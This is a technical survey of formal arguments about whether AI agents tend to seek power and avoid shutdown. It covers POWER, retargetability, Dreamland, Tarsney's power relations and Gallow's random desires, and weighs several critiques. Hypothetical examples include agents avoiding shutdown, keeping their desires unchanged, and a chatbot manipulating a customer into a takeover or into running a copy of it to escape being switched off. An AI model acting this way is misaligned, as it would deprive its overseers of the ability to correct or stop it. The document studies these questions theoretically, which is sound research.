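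Convergence disappears in the last row because the agent's actions are part of the outcome. After the fatal flip, the agent can still choose pixels, although nothing happens to them. Choosing pixel 1 forty-nine times produces the same images as choosing pixel 2 forty-nine times, but the records of actions differ and a goal can assign them different values, so death no longer reduces the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. Every record that begins with the fatal flip has a counterpart that begins with pixel 2, and swapping the records in each pair turns any goal that favours one flip into one that favours the other. Turner says that optimal behaviour for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

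These results are consistent. Every goal about images is also a goal about actions and images that ignores the actions, but such goals are a tiny part of the larger class, so their tendency disappears in the class as a whole. To predict whether a particular agent will avoid shutdown, we therefore have to decide which class its goal is typical of. For a cleaning robot, getting the kitchen into a certain condition is a goal about states, and never raising its arm is a goal about actions. Turner concludes that instrumental convergence comes from caring about what happens in the world, and contrasts this with designs that select actions according to whether a supervisor would approve of them.

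A modeller can also move a goal from one class to another by adding a log of past actions to what the agent observes, which has led to a dispute about what the theorems establish. Turner remarks that some worlds contain such a log without a modeller adding one. If the laws of a world are reversible and the agent sees its complete state, each sequence of actions leaves a different trace, so the situation is essentially the one in the last row. An agent that sees only part of such a world may miss the traces, so convergence can return. Partial observation can therefore allow a general theorem to apply, although it had seemed to be an obstacle to one.

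### Agents that don't optimise

Everything so far assumes that the agent picks a best lottery. Turner and Tadepalli replaced this with a much weaker condition. Let θ stand for the settings of some decision procedure, such as the utility function it uses, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that it ends up with an outcome in B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

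if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

In other words, whenever the settings favour A, the same rearrangement of them makes the procedure favour B.

For a stronger conclusion, Turner and Tadepalli require n permutations. Each must turn settings that favour A into allowed settings that favour B, and different permutations must never lead to the same settings. They prove, by the same counting argument as before, that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. Optimality was needed only to guarantee that swapping the utilities would swap the choice.

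A simplified Pac-Man game shows how broad the condition is. The game ends when a ghost eats Pac-Man or when Pac-Man eats a cherry or an apple, and the utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximises utility eats a fruit in four of the six cases. So does an agent that *minimises* utility, because the ghost has the lowest value in only two. An agent that picks an outcome at random survives with probability 2/3 in every case. An agent that always picks the ghost, whatever the utilities, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

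An agent might regard any outcome worth at least 3 as good enough and pick at random among those. If the ghost is worth 0, which happens in two of the six cases, the agent certainly survives. In the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits are both good enough, so the agent has an even chance of dying. The theorem holds, because two cases favour a fruit and none favours the ghost. But since the agent is as likely to die as to survive in most cases, "tends to seek power" does not mean that it would probably do what it takes to stay alive in most cases.

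The random chooser picks a final outcome at random and then does whatever brings it about, so it must already be very competent. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel randomly.

Without the optimality assumption, asking which option is favoured under most settings can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a procedure has three settings. Under these it picks the hall with probability 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, the kitchen with probability 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and the garden with probability 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. The hall is then more likely than the kitchen under two of the three settings, the kitchen is more likely than the garden under two, and the garden is more likely than the hall under two. These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't serve as a scale of power. This doesn't happen with a perfect optimiser, because two options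 are then compared by counting the settings under which each is optimal.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which points are very rare. The player starts on a platform and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. If a procedure picks its first action according to a reward for each action, it is retargetable from "down" to the other four, so it favours those four under at least four times as many settings as it favours "down". They also show this for a simple learning algorithm that tries out actions and records which earned the most reward.

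But if every first action except "down" killed the player, a procedure that is retargetable over *actions* would usually choose a fatal one, whereas going down and surviving would be optimal for most rewards over *later states*. Goals about actions and goals about images differ in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over actions seems less concerning, though also less useful in practice.

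They therefore turn to the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the score, the inventory and the surroundings can all differ. Suppose each screen has its own reward, and a procedure finds the best reachable screen. The reward functions for which it leaves the first room then outnumber those for which it stays by at least n to 1, where n is the ratio of outside to inside screens, rounded down. Nobody could run this procedure, because it would have to search every possible series of 1,000 actions.

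For algorithms used in practice, Turner and Tadepalli use a simpler reward with one number for each of four items: keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room whatever the four numbers are, so it isn't retargetable towards leaving. A better algorithm might also be able to explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword. If it stays in the first room to collect the key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, so swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. This step is loose, because an agent that could end the game with both items would leave under any positive rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, should be even more retargetable.

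This argument rests on reasoning about what the algorithms can do, not on new training runs. It supports the modest and plausible conclusion that an agent can't pursue distant outcomes that its training never discovered, and that a training method that discovers more of them gives its users more ways to redirect the agent. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

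### What follows for trained agents

In this framework, the decision procedure can be a whole training process that takes a reward function as its setting and produces an agent that brings about some outcome. Retargetability then describes the training process, and power-seeking describes the resulting agent. This is an advantage over the earlier theorems because one can reason about most reward functions without computing the outcome of training on any of them.

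To reach a conclusion about real systems, Turner and Tadepalli add assumptions they label as speculation. A highly trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and different rewards in training may give it different goals. If so, advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions. They say this doesn't prove anyone will build such agents. The conclusion requires the training to be retargetable, and it wouldn't be worrying if the agents were aligned with human interests. Their theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they say they don't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

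*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses trained agents. Thorstad groups it with the theorems of Turner and his co-authors in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Training rules out some goals, so a trained agent's goal is not an arbitrary member of an orbit. One way to account for this is the requirement that permuted settings be among those allowed.

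Suppose training has fixed how much the robot values the kitchen and the hall, but the robot has never been in the off state or the three rooms beyond the hall. Reassigning values among those four states doesn't conflict with anything it learned, so three quarters of the remaining variants still favour a room over being off. If training also included many shutdowns, with a reward for accepting them, it would fix the value of being off. Swapping that value with a room's would then conflict with training, and the argument would fail. Even in the first case, treating the remaining variants as equally likely is a strong assumption, because learning systems tend to extend what they have learned to similar situations.

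Thorstad attacks the same assumption with an example about his own character, which accompanies his complaint that permuted values are "motivationally inert". He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. By the counting law, three quarters of the permutations of these values rank a crime highest, just as three quarters favour a room over the off state. But he doesn't think he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly make him likelier to commit one. He expects a superintelligent agent to learn, even from imperfect data, that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

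The best reply is that the retargetable thing is the training process. Permuted goals don't motivate an agent, but they may correspond to other settings of the process that made it, and developers deliberately build processes that respond to their settings. The same method is supposed to produce a cleaner or a chess player, depending on the reward. Thorstad's upbringing was not designed to give him whatever values someone chose, so many of the alternative goals may be easy to produce in an AI system but not in him.

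That answers the charge that permutations are irrelevant, but it doesn't show how often the bad ones occur. Developers use a tiny and carefully chosen fraction of the possible reward functions, and they test the results. Most possible reward functions could favor power-seeking even if few of the ones developers use do. Thorstad is therefore reasonable to demand specific assumptions about how agents learn and what they learn from, which the counting law can't supply.

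Turner later developed his own doubts about the theorems, for a different reason. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the original results, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main criticism was that it treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, rewards usually serve to adjust a network. In a simple version, a reward of 2 strengthens the tendencies behind an action twice as much as a reward of 1 does. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward or have the goal of getting more of it. A robot trained with rewards for a clean kitchen might acquire a habit of wiping any surface it sees, and a different reward function wouldn't necessarily give it a correspondingly different goal.

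Turner thinks the paper with Tadepalli makes this mistake to a lesser degree, because it deals with learned policies and treats rewards more realistically. The criticism doesn't undermine the retargetability theorem, which requires a reward function only as a setting of the training process. But anyone applying the theorem to a particular system must show that permuting the rewards in training would change which outcomes the trained agent brings about. The argument about *Montezuma's Revenge* is an attempt to show this for one game and a reward with four adjustable numbers.

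## How the choice of states and actions changes the answer

The theorems about lotteries don't require the Markov property or full observation, but they do require a list of outcomes to permute. Tarsney's framework also requires a list, because his condition that a goal distribution treat all outcomes alike makes sense only for a fixed, finite set of outcomes. One modeller might list "off" as a single outcome, while another lists "off in the kitchen" and "off in the hall" separately. If each treats all the outcomes on their own list alike, they make different assumptions about what agents want.

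An encoding is the choice of which situations count as distinct states, observations and actions. A small change in the encoding can reverse a result. In the detour example from Turner and colleagues, the road to three final states gives a very patient agent more POWER than the road to only two of them, but the first road is optimal with probability only 1/3. Suppose we modify their example so that each final state also records which road the agent took. There are then five final states, three at the end of the first road and two at the end of the second. The roads are the same and so is the POWER on each, but the first road is now optimal with probability 3/5.

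If no encoding of a given world is the right one, the agent's power in that world has no definite value until someone chooses an encoding.

### The sales chatbot

In 2021 a commenter who posted as ofer raised this problem with Turner in a long public exchange, using the example of a chatbot salesperson. The state is all the text that the customer and the chatbot have written so far, including any messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Each message therefore leads to a state that no other sequence of messages can reach. If the customer's replies are predictable and the chatbot always has the same number of messages to choose from, the state graph is a regular tree, with the same number of branches at every fork and no branches that rejoin. The possible futures then have the same structure from every state, so POWER is equal everywhere if the states have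 independent rewards from the same distribution.

Unpredictable replies can lower POWER, so the sales chatbot can, oddly, have more power without a customer than with one. Suppose it has one message left, can choose between two, and gets an independent uniform reward for each possible final transcript. If nobody is there to answer, POWER is 2/3, the expected best of two draws. If the customer gives one of two equally likely replies to each message, the chatbot can only choose between two averages of two draws, and POWER falls to 37/60, or about 0.62.

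Next, suppose that one message would manipulate the customer into running a program that seizes most of the computers on the internet. ofer thought this looked like a clear case of instrumental convergence, yet POWER is no higher after this message than after any other. Turner agreed about POWER but denied that it was missing anything. Nothing that happens in the world changes what the chatbot can write next, so for every goal about transcripts that favours the takeover message, swapping that message with another gives a goal that favours the other message.

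In reply, ofer redefined the state as the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, with the chatbot's text appearing somewhere on the planet at each step. If the atoms always preserve traces of past messages, the graph is again a regular tree. Turner answered that this is the same model with more elaborate labels, because the agent still just writes one string after another. So if most goals don't favour particular strings in one version, they can't in the other.

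Turner is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't make the chatbot any safer. A chatbot that aims to maximise the customer's payments might well choose the takeover message, and somebody might give a chatbot that goal. Turner was asking about most of the goals the model can express, whereas ofer wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them.

### The action log

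ofer also had an argument that applies to every environment. Take any model and add a device that records all the agent's actions but affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph becomes a regular tree, and POWER is equal everywhere. It seemed absurd to ofer that a passive recorder could make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying.

The robot that can switch itself off or go on to one of three rooms gives a small version of this. Suppose that once it is off it can still choose one of three actions, which move nothing but leave a permanent record. There are now three final off states, one for each record. With uniform rewards, POWER after switching off rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the same as in the hall. The two branches have the same shape, so switching off and staying on are each optimal with probability 1/2. Without the record, a very patient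 robot would stay on with probability 3/4. (These figures for the recorded actions are a fresh calculation, not part of the exchange.)

Turner accepted that convergence disappears for most goals about the logged states, much as it does for goals about sequences of actions and images. But he pointed out that each original goal is still available as a goal that ignores the log. An agent with such a goal behaves exactly as before. If we draw goals only from that group, the tendency to avoid shutdown returns.

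ofer asked why the log should get special treatment when an ordinary security camera could also record what the robot does. Turner replied that a camera in the room can't record the choices of a robot that has been blown up, but the log keeps recording them. ofer then imagined an intact robot locked in a small box, where a detector picks up its choices. The robot could affect almost nothing outside the box, but the record would keep growing.

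This last example is good because it doesn't need magic. It also shows that they disagreed more about goals than about logs. Turner's reply recovers the familiar result by considering only goals that ignore what happens in the box. This restriction may be entirely reasonable, but it comes from a judgement about which goals agents have, not from the structure of the environment.

### Does the agent's design fix the encoding?

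Turner once thought his results depended on subjective modelling choices, but he had changed his mind by the time of this exchange. Engineers building an agent decide what information its policy receives and what signals it outputs. For Pac-Man, the input might be the current game screen and the output a direction. These choices, together with the rules of the game, determine the states, actions and transitions, as long as the screen contains everything needed to predict the next screen.

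Turner's test case was the screen that appears when the red ghost catches Pac-Man. How many states this screen represents depends on how the particular agent receives its input, and for Pac-Man it is false that the screen is five googolplex different states that look alike. (A googolplex is a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.) Turner agreed that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because death would offer so many endings to choose from.

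Adam Shimi, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that the interface determines the model but thought that this only moved the subjective choice to the design of the interface. Pac-Man could equally have three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Surviving would then offer no more options than dying. Shimi expected practical pressures to rule out such extremes, because an agent with only those three states would play badly and one with an enormous number of death states would be unusable. He thought there might be no single correct encoding among those left, but that the reasonable ones would probably lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

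Turner said that to make a forecast, we should combine the facts about the environment with our beliefs about which of the possible architectures people will build and which reward functions they'll use with each. Nothing in the forecast is then arbitrary, though it can be uncertain. He also thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would matter little in practice, but he did not defend that claim.

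So Turner has the stronger argument for an existing agent, and Shimi has the stronger argument for a measure that is supposed to describe the world. We can't say how much POWER a robot has in a house until we know what input its software receives. If its engineers add a memory of its own commands, the answer can change even though the house and the robot's body stay the same. Adding this kind of memory is normal. Chatbots, for example, typically receive their own earlier messages as input, so if we take the transcript as the state, POWER is almost no help in identifying which message to worry about.

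The reward may also depend on something the agent doesn't sense. Suppose the owner rewards the robot according to the state of a cupboard that its camera can't see. Two situations that look the same to the robot can then differ in reward, so a list of what the robot can see leaves out differences that matter to its training. Another participant in the 2021 discussion expected problems like this to be common. Turner said he couldn't follow the objection without a concrete example, and they didn't resolve it.

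### An agent inside the world it models

In ofer's Earth-like model, the text appears by magic because an ordinary chatbot runs on a computer that is part of the world. If the state includes every atom, it includes the chatbot's hardware. ofer didn't know how to define the transition rule for the agent's actions once the computer is down. ofer suggested setting aside this problem, which researchers call embedded agency.

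Ignoring the fact that a chatbot can be switched off changes the result. Suppose a chatbot writes three messages, choosing between two options each time, and one of the possible first messages makes the operator switch off its computer. If text keeps appearing after the shutdown, four transcripts can follow either first message, and each first message is optimal with probability 1/2 when the goal assigns independent uniform values to the final transcripts. If the shutdown stops the text, only one transcript can follow the message that causes it, so the other message is optimal with probability 4/5. Much of the apparent failure of POWER in ofer's example therefore comes from assuming that the chatbot keeps writing whatever happens to its computer. ofer called it a new and interesting thought that states in which the chatbot can protect its computer might have more POWER.

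A modeller who includes the computer in the modelled world still has to say when the agent has stopped acting. Suppose the chatbot persuades a customer to run a copy of it on another machine, and the operator then switches off the original. People worried about powerful AI systems have this kind of case in mind. The agent has no options left if its actions are only the first machine's outputs, but it may have as many as before if the copy's outputs also count. An MDP can represent either version, so the modeller must decide what counts as the agent before writing down its actions. Turner conceded that embedded agency complicates matters and was fairly confident that POWER would give sensible answers for any appropriate model, though nobody in the exchange said how to recognise one.

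### Dreamland

Thorstad constructs a counterexample by replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can get from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the ordinary rooms. The theorem usually used to explain why agents avoid shutdown then implies that, for most goal distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going to a room.

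Thorstad doesn't work out numbers, but we can adapt the robot example by replacing the off state with five dream states and letting the robot stay in any of them indefinitely. Wherever it enters, it can be in the best of the five on the next step, so POWER is 5/6 at every discount rate, compared with 3/4 in the hall. For a very patient robot, the best of the eight final states is a dream with probability 5/8 and a room with probability 3/8. The table compares this robot with the original and with the one whose useless actions leave a record. The last two rows are variations calculated for this report with the same formulas, not results from the literature.

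| What follows switching off | POWER after switching off | POWER in the hall | Chance that switching off is optimal, for a very patient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off state | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Three recorded but useless actions | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Five dream states | 5/6 | 3/4 | 5/8 |

At discount rates between 0 and 1, the copying theorems cover the robot with Dreamland's five dreams, though they didn't cover the original robot with ordinary shutdown. This robot can spend a step in the dream where it enters and then settle in another, which matches spending a step in the hall and then settling in a room.

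Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies but thinks both create problems for them. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise all the dreams as much the same and value them similarly. He is sympathetic to this reply, but defenders who make it must give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. In an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad added that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we can no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results.

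Turner's comments on Pac-Man had already committed him to something like the first reply. If an agent's encoding distinguishes a vast number of endings after death, then most goals over those endings favour dying. But it doesn't follow that Dreamland would make a good safety measure. A robot whose goal is a clean kitchen has no reason to count sheep, however many ways of counting them there are. Agents that did enter Dreamland would be safe only because Thorstad stipulates that nothing can disturb it. A real computer needs electricity to count sheep, so an agent that cared about the count would have a reason to stop people from unplugging the computer.

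The second reply is therefore the important one, and there the objection succeeds, because a count of states can't be evidence about behaviour if we are free to change the count by dividing states that the agent regards as equivalent. The objection doesn't show that capable agents would accept shutdown. Tarsney reads Thorstad's arguments in the same way, as showing that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false.

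### Ways to decide which differences count

*Weighting goals by simplicity.* ofer proposed giving more probability to goals with short descriptions. A goal that gives every dream the same value will often be simpler than one that gives each dream its own. Suppose a share q of goals treats the five dreams alike, with one uniform draw for all of them, and the rest draw a separate value for each. A very patient robot then prefers Dreamland with probability

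q × 1/4 + (1 − q) × 5/8

This is below a half whenever q is more than one third. Even with an enormous number of dreams, the threshold rises only to two thirds. So if at least two thirds of goals ignore the differences between dreams, the robot will usually stay on, or at worst be as likely to stay on as not, however many dreams Dreamland contains.

This is a real improvement, but it breaks the symmetry that the theorems use. Under Tarsney's condition, for example, any group of five outcomes must be as likely to share a value as any other. There are 56 ways to choose five of the robot's eight outcomes, so among goals that give exactly five outcomes the same value, only 1 in 56 gives it to the five dreams. One can still put a simplicity-weighted distribution into the formula for POWER, as Turner told ofer, but his theorems about most distributions don't determine the result.

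Simplicity also doesn't reliably pick out the goals ofer had in mind. Turner pointed out that a goal can reward any sequence of actions by checking whether the log begins with it, and "count as many sheep as possible" is no harder to describe. ofer replied that such goals are rare among goals that use the log. Assigning arbitrary values to every sequence of ten yes-or-no actions takes at least 1,024 bits, one for each sequence. Both points are correct, but neither gives the total weight of simple goals that depend on the log, which is what we'd need. That weight also depends on the language of the descriptions. In a language with a built-in word for the sheep count, a short description can tell dreams apart.

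A modeller can merge states that the agent would value alike without changing any decision. If a goal gives all the dreams the same reward, and they all offer the same future, the modeller can merge them. Dreamland then has a single off state again, and the robot stays on with probability 3/4. Merging states that differ only in their action log removes ofer's problem in the same way.

But if the robot doesn't care which of the three rooms it is in, the rooms should also merge by the same rule, leaving one way to be on and one way to be off. With independent uniform values for the two, each is better half the time. To get back to 3/4, we have to assume that typical agents care about the differences between rooms but not between dreams. That is plausible for a cleaning robot, but it is an assumption about the agent's values, which were supposed to be unknown.

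Turner's answer for Pac-Man is to count only the states that the agent can distinguish. This works well against states that a critic has merely invented, but it doesn't deal with Dreamland, since an agent that counts sheep can presumably tell ten sheep from eleven. It also makes far too many distinctions for an agent that sees every pixel of a webcam image.

Turner has since moved towards a narrower position. He thinks the theorems may still have interesting implications for goals that an agent represents internally and applies to its own categories when it plans, as opposed to optimal policies for a reward function. If a system plans in terms of kitchens and batteries, the states would be defined in those terms and would not distinguish between things the system never represents as different. This is probably the most natural encoding for predicting what the system will do. But nobody has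 a list of those categories for a learned model, so somebody would have to extract them from the network before counting anything.

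## Comparing power in decision trees with arbitrary goals

Tarsney takes the list of outcomes as given and considers how far we can rank situations by power while assuming as little as possible about the agent's goals. His decision trees have choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability. There must be at least three outcomes, and every path ends in one of them. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility.

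As in Turner's work on lotteries, Tarsney describes a position in the tree by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from there. Tarsney's sets also include mixtures of lotteries, because the agent may randomise. A robot that can choose between two rooms can therefore imitate a robot whose room is decided by a coin toss, so we can compare the two robots' power.

### Random goals and three strengths of convergence

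To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, Tarsney puts three conditions on the goal distribution:

- It is *symmetric*: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any rearrangement of it.
- It is *regular*: every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally.

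He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. For example, the distribution could mostly produce agents that like every outcome except one, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the exception.

A random agent has a utility function drawn from such a distribution and chooses at random between equally good options. A relation of the form "A gives more power than B", where A and B are positions the agent could move to, is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose A as B, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose A, and *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses A with probability 1. These must hold for every goal distribution that meets the three conditions.

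### Four power relations

Tarsney defines four relations, which differ in how A's set of lotteries has to be larger than B's.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | After some swap of outcomes, A offers everything B offers, and more | Weak only |
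| Permuted interiority | After some swap of outcomes, B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set | Strict |

Suppose door A leads to a choice between the kitchen and the garden, and door B leads only to the kitchen, so A includes every option in B. A robot that prefers the garden takes door A, and one that prefers the kitchen picks a door at random. If the robot is equally likely to prefer either room and is never indifferent between them, it takes door A three quarters of the time. In general, for any lottery that A offers and B does not, there is a utility function for which that lottery beats everything in B, and this remains true if the utilities change slightly. Regularity guarantees that such functions have positive probability, and all other agents like A at least as much as B.

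Interiority means that from any lottery in B, A lets the agent move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, but A lets the agent raise any one of them to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. An agent with any preferences does better with A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can help an agent in roughly this way. But the relation is very demanding. It fails if the agent in B can make even one outcome certain or impossible, because B's set then touches the edge of the space of lotteries and can't lie in the interior of another set. The relation therefore never applies in a deterministic gridworld.

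Permuted inclusion is close to Turner's idea of a copy. Symmetry makes B and its copy equally attractive to a random agent. Adding lotteries to A can't make A worse, but it may not make A more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and those with the opposite preference go down. The extra lower lottery appeals only to agents that would go down without it, so the two choices are equally likely.

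Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose that going down gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and lets the agent add 0.02 to any one of them by taking 0.01 from each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 0.52, 0.50 and 0 slightly prefers the first, but it now goes down, because its expected utility is about 0.429 if it goes down and 0.427 if it goes up. Agents that are nearly indifferent between the first two outcomes now all go down, which makes going down more likely overall. The convergence isn't absolute, because an agent that strongly prefers the first outcome still goes up.

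### Why no complete ranking works

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these relations. Tarsney proves that no other definition could rank every pair of decision trees and still be even weakly convergent.

Two options are enough for the proof. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent remove any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 by removing the fourth, but only 5/6 by raising one of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second.

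If every agent dislikes one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the disliked one, the goal distribution is symmetric and every agent chooses removal. If every agent likes only one outcome, every agent chooses raising. Neither distribution is regular, because each rules out most utility functions. We can fix this by adding tiny random errors to the utilities and drawing 1% of agents uniformly from all possible utility functions, and at least 99% will still make the same choice. A complete ranking must place one option at least as high as the other, and either way, one of these two distributions makes it wrong. The same argument works for n outcomes, with probabilities of 1/(n − 1) after removal, and 3/(n + 2) and 1/(n + 2) after raising.

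Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy to please and hard to please. Agents that are easy to please want protection against a few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of the few good outcomes.

A numerical measure must rank one of them above the other or score them equally. Suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and we score each option by the average of the best expected utility it allows, much as POWER does. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work, but they follow from standard results about uniform draws.

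| Number of outcomes | Average best value, removing one | Average best value, raising one | Chance that the agent chooses removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.38 |

With four outcomes, removal is better than raising exactly when the two middle utilities have a larger sum than the highest and lowest, which happens half the time. Removal is better more than half the time with three outcomes, and less than half the time with five. These results depend on the uniform distribution, which the decision tree does not specify.

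Some measures make the assumption less obvious. Tarsney considers one that doesn't mention goals. It takes the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. But the probability of a set is also the expected utility of an agent that values the outcomes in it at 1 and all others at 0. Averaging over sets therefore gives the same number as averaging over agents that value each outcome at 1 or 0 by a fair coin toss. For the two options above, this measure also gives a tie at about 0.65 with four outcomes. It is higher for removal with three outcomes and for raising with five.

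The same argument explains why exact copies matter so much in the earlier theorems. In the robot example, the robot can switch off for certain or try to enter one of three rooms, but one attempt in a hundred sends it to one of the other two rooms at random. It stays on three quarters of the time if it likes only one of the four outcomes, but switches off three quarters of the time if it dislikes only one. In the second case, unless the robot dislikes being off, switching off is worth 1, while trying to enter a good room is worth only 0.995 because it might end up in the bad one.

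So if we know only that the robot's goals meet Tarsney's conditions, we can't say whether it is more likely to avoid shutdown or accept it. This suggests that extending the earlier theorems to "almost similar" options would require further assumptions about goals.

### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), makes stronger assumptions about goals and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He represents a superintelligent agent's desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world might go. Each number has the same expected value, is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount, and gives no information about any other number. These conditions rule out both distributions in Tarsney's proof.

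Gallow shows that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically about its average, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, the expected utility of an act that leads to one world for certain varies as much as the value of a single world. The expected utility of an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds varies only half as much, because good and bad values partly cancel. The act whose expected utility varies more is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that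 leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours acquiring technology or greater intelligence, since their results are hard to predict.

Gallow also finds that an agent tends to keep its options open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes have independent values from the same distribution, the first day's prize is the best with probability only 1/5, so the agent usually waits. For a similar reason, the agent tends to avoid changing its own desires. In Gallow's example, it can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly choose the first. The agent may care about the change itself, so getting the first prize with changed desires counts as a third outcome. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires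 with probability 2/3, because two of the three outcomes are available only if it does.

But keeping its options open can lead an agent to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to begin by playing.

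These results depend on distinguishing worlds very finely. Gallow assumes "grand world" decisions, in which each world includes a record of the agent's choice. He thinks we shouldn't assume that an agent that wants to calculate digits of π wouldn't mind interrupting the calculation to reuse humanity's atoms. Including the choice in each world has the same effect as adding an action log. No outcome can then follow two different choices, so inclusion and both interiority relations never hold between different choices. Permuted inclusion can still hold, and it is now strictly convergent, because some goals place B's value between the values of its copy in A and A's extra lottery. Gallow's bias towards waiting is an instance of this.

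A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that equal odds between two complete plans don't determine which first action is more likely. The commenter imagined an agent that makes small changes to a long list of numbers describing the world, but can first improve its technology to make later changes larger. Nearly all the best plans might begin with this improvement, even though any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that two biases compete, because more plans might begin with the improvement but their results might be less predictable. The commenter then proposed a version with no uncertainty and the same number of later actions whether or not the agent improves its technology first.

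The commenter is right about the first action, but the example needs another assumption. If every world has an independent value, larger changes give no advantage, because each first action leads to equally many, equally promising worlds. Larger changes help if similar worlds have similar values, because a series of small changes then reaches only worlds about as good as the present one. Other commenters thought the assumption of similar values was much more realistic than independence, and it surely is for goals that anybody would actually give a machine.

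### The charge of triviality

Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively without giving anything up, having more of it is useful by definition, but so is having birthday candles without giving anything up. If power means having more options, it isn't always valuable, because choosing among more options takes more thought and may cause resentment. Something can also be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad relies on the same distinction.

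Tarsney replies that his relations don't refer to the agent's own ends, and that his results are elementary but not tautologies. The results also imply that an agent may give something up to gain power. In the example, B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while A lets the agent raise any one of them to 0.4. An agent that likes only one outcome would accept up to a one-in-six risk of a worthless outcome to get A instead of B.

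He adds that inclusion covers several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

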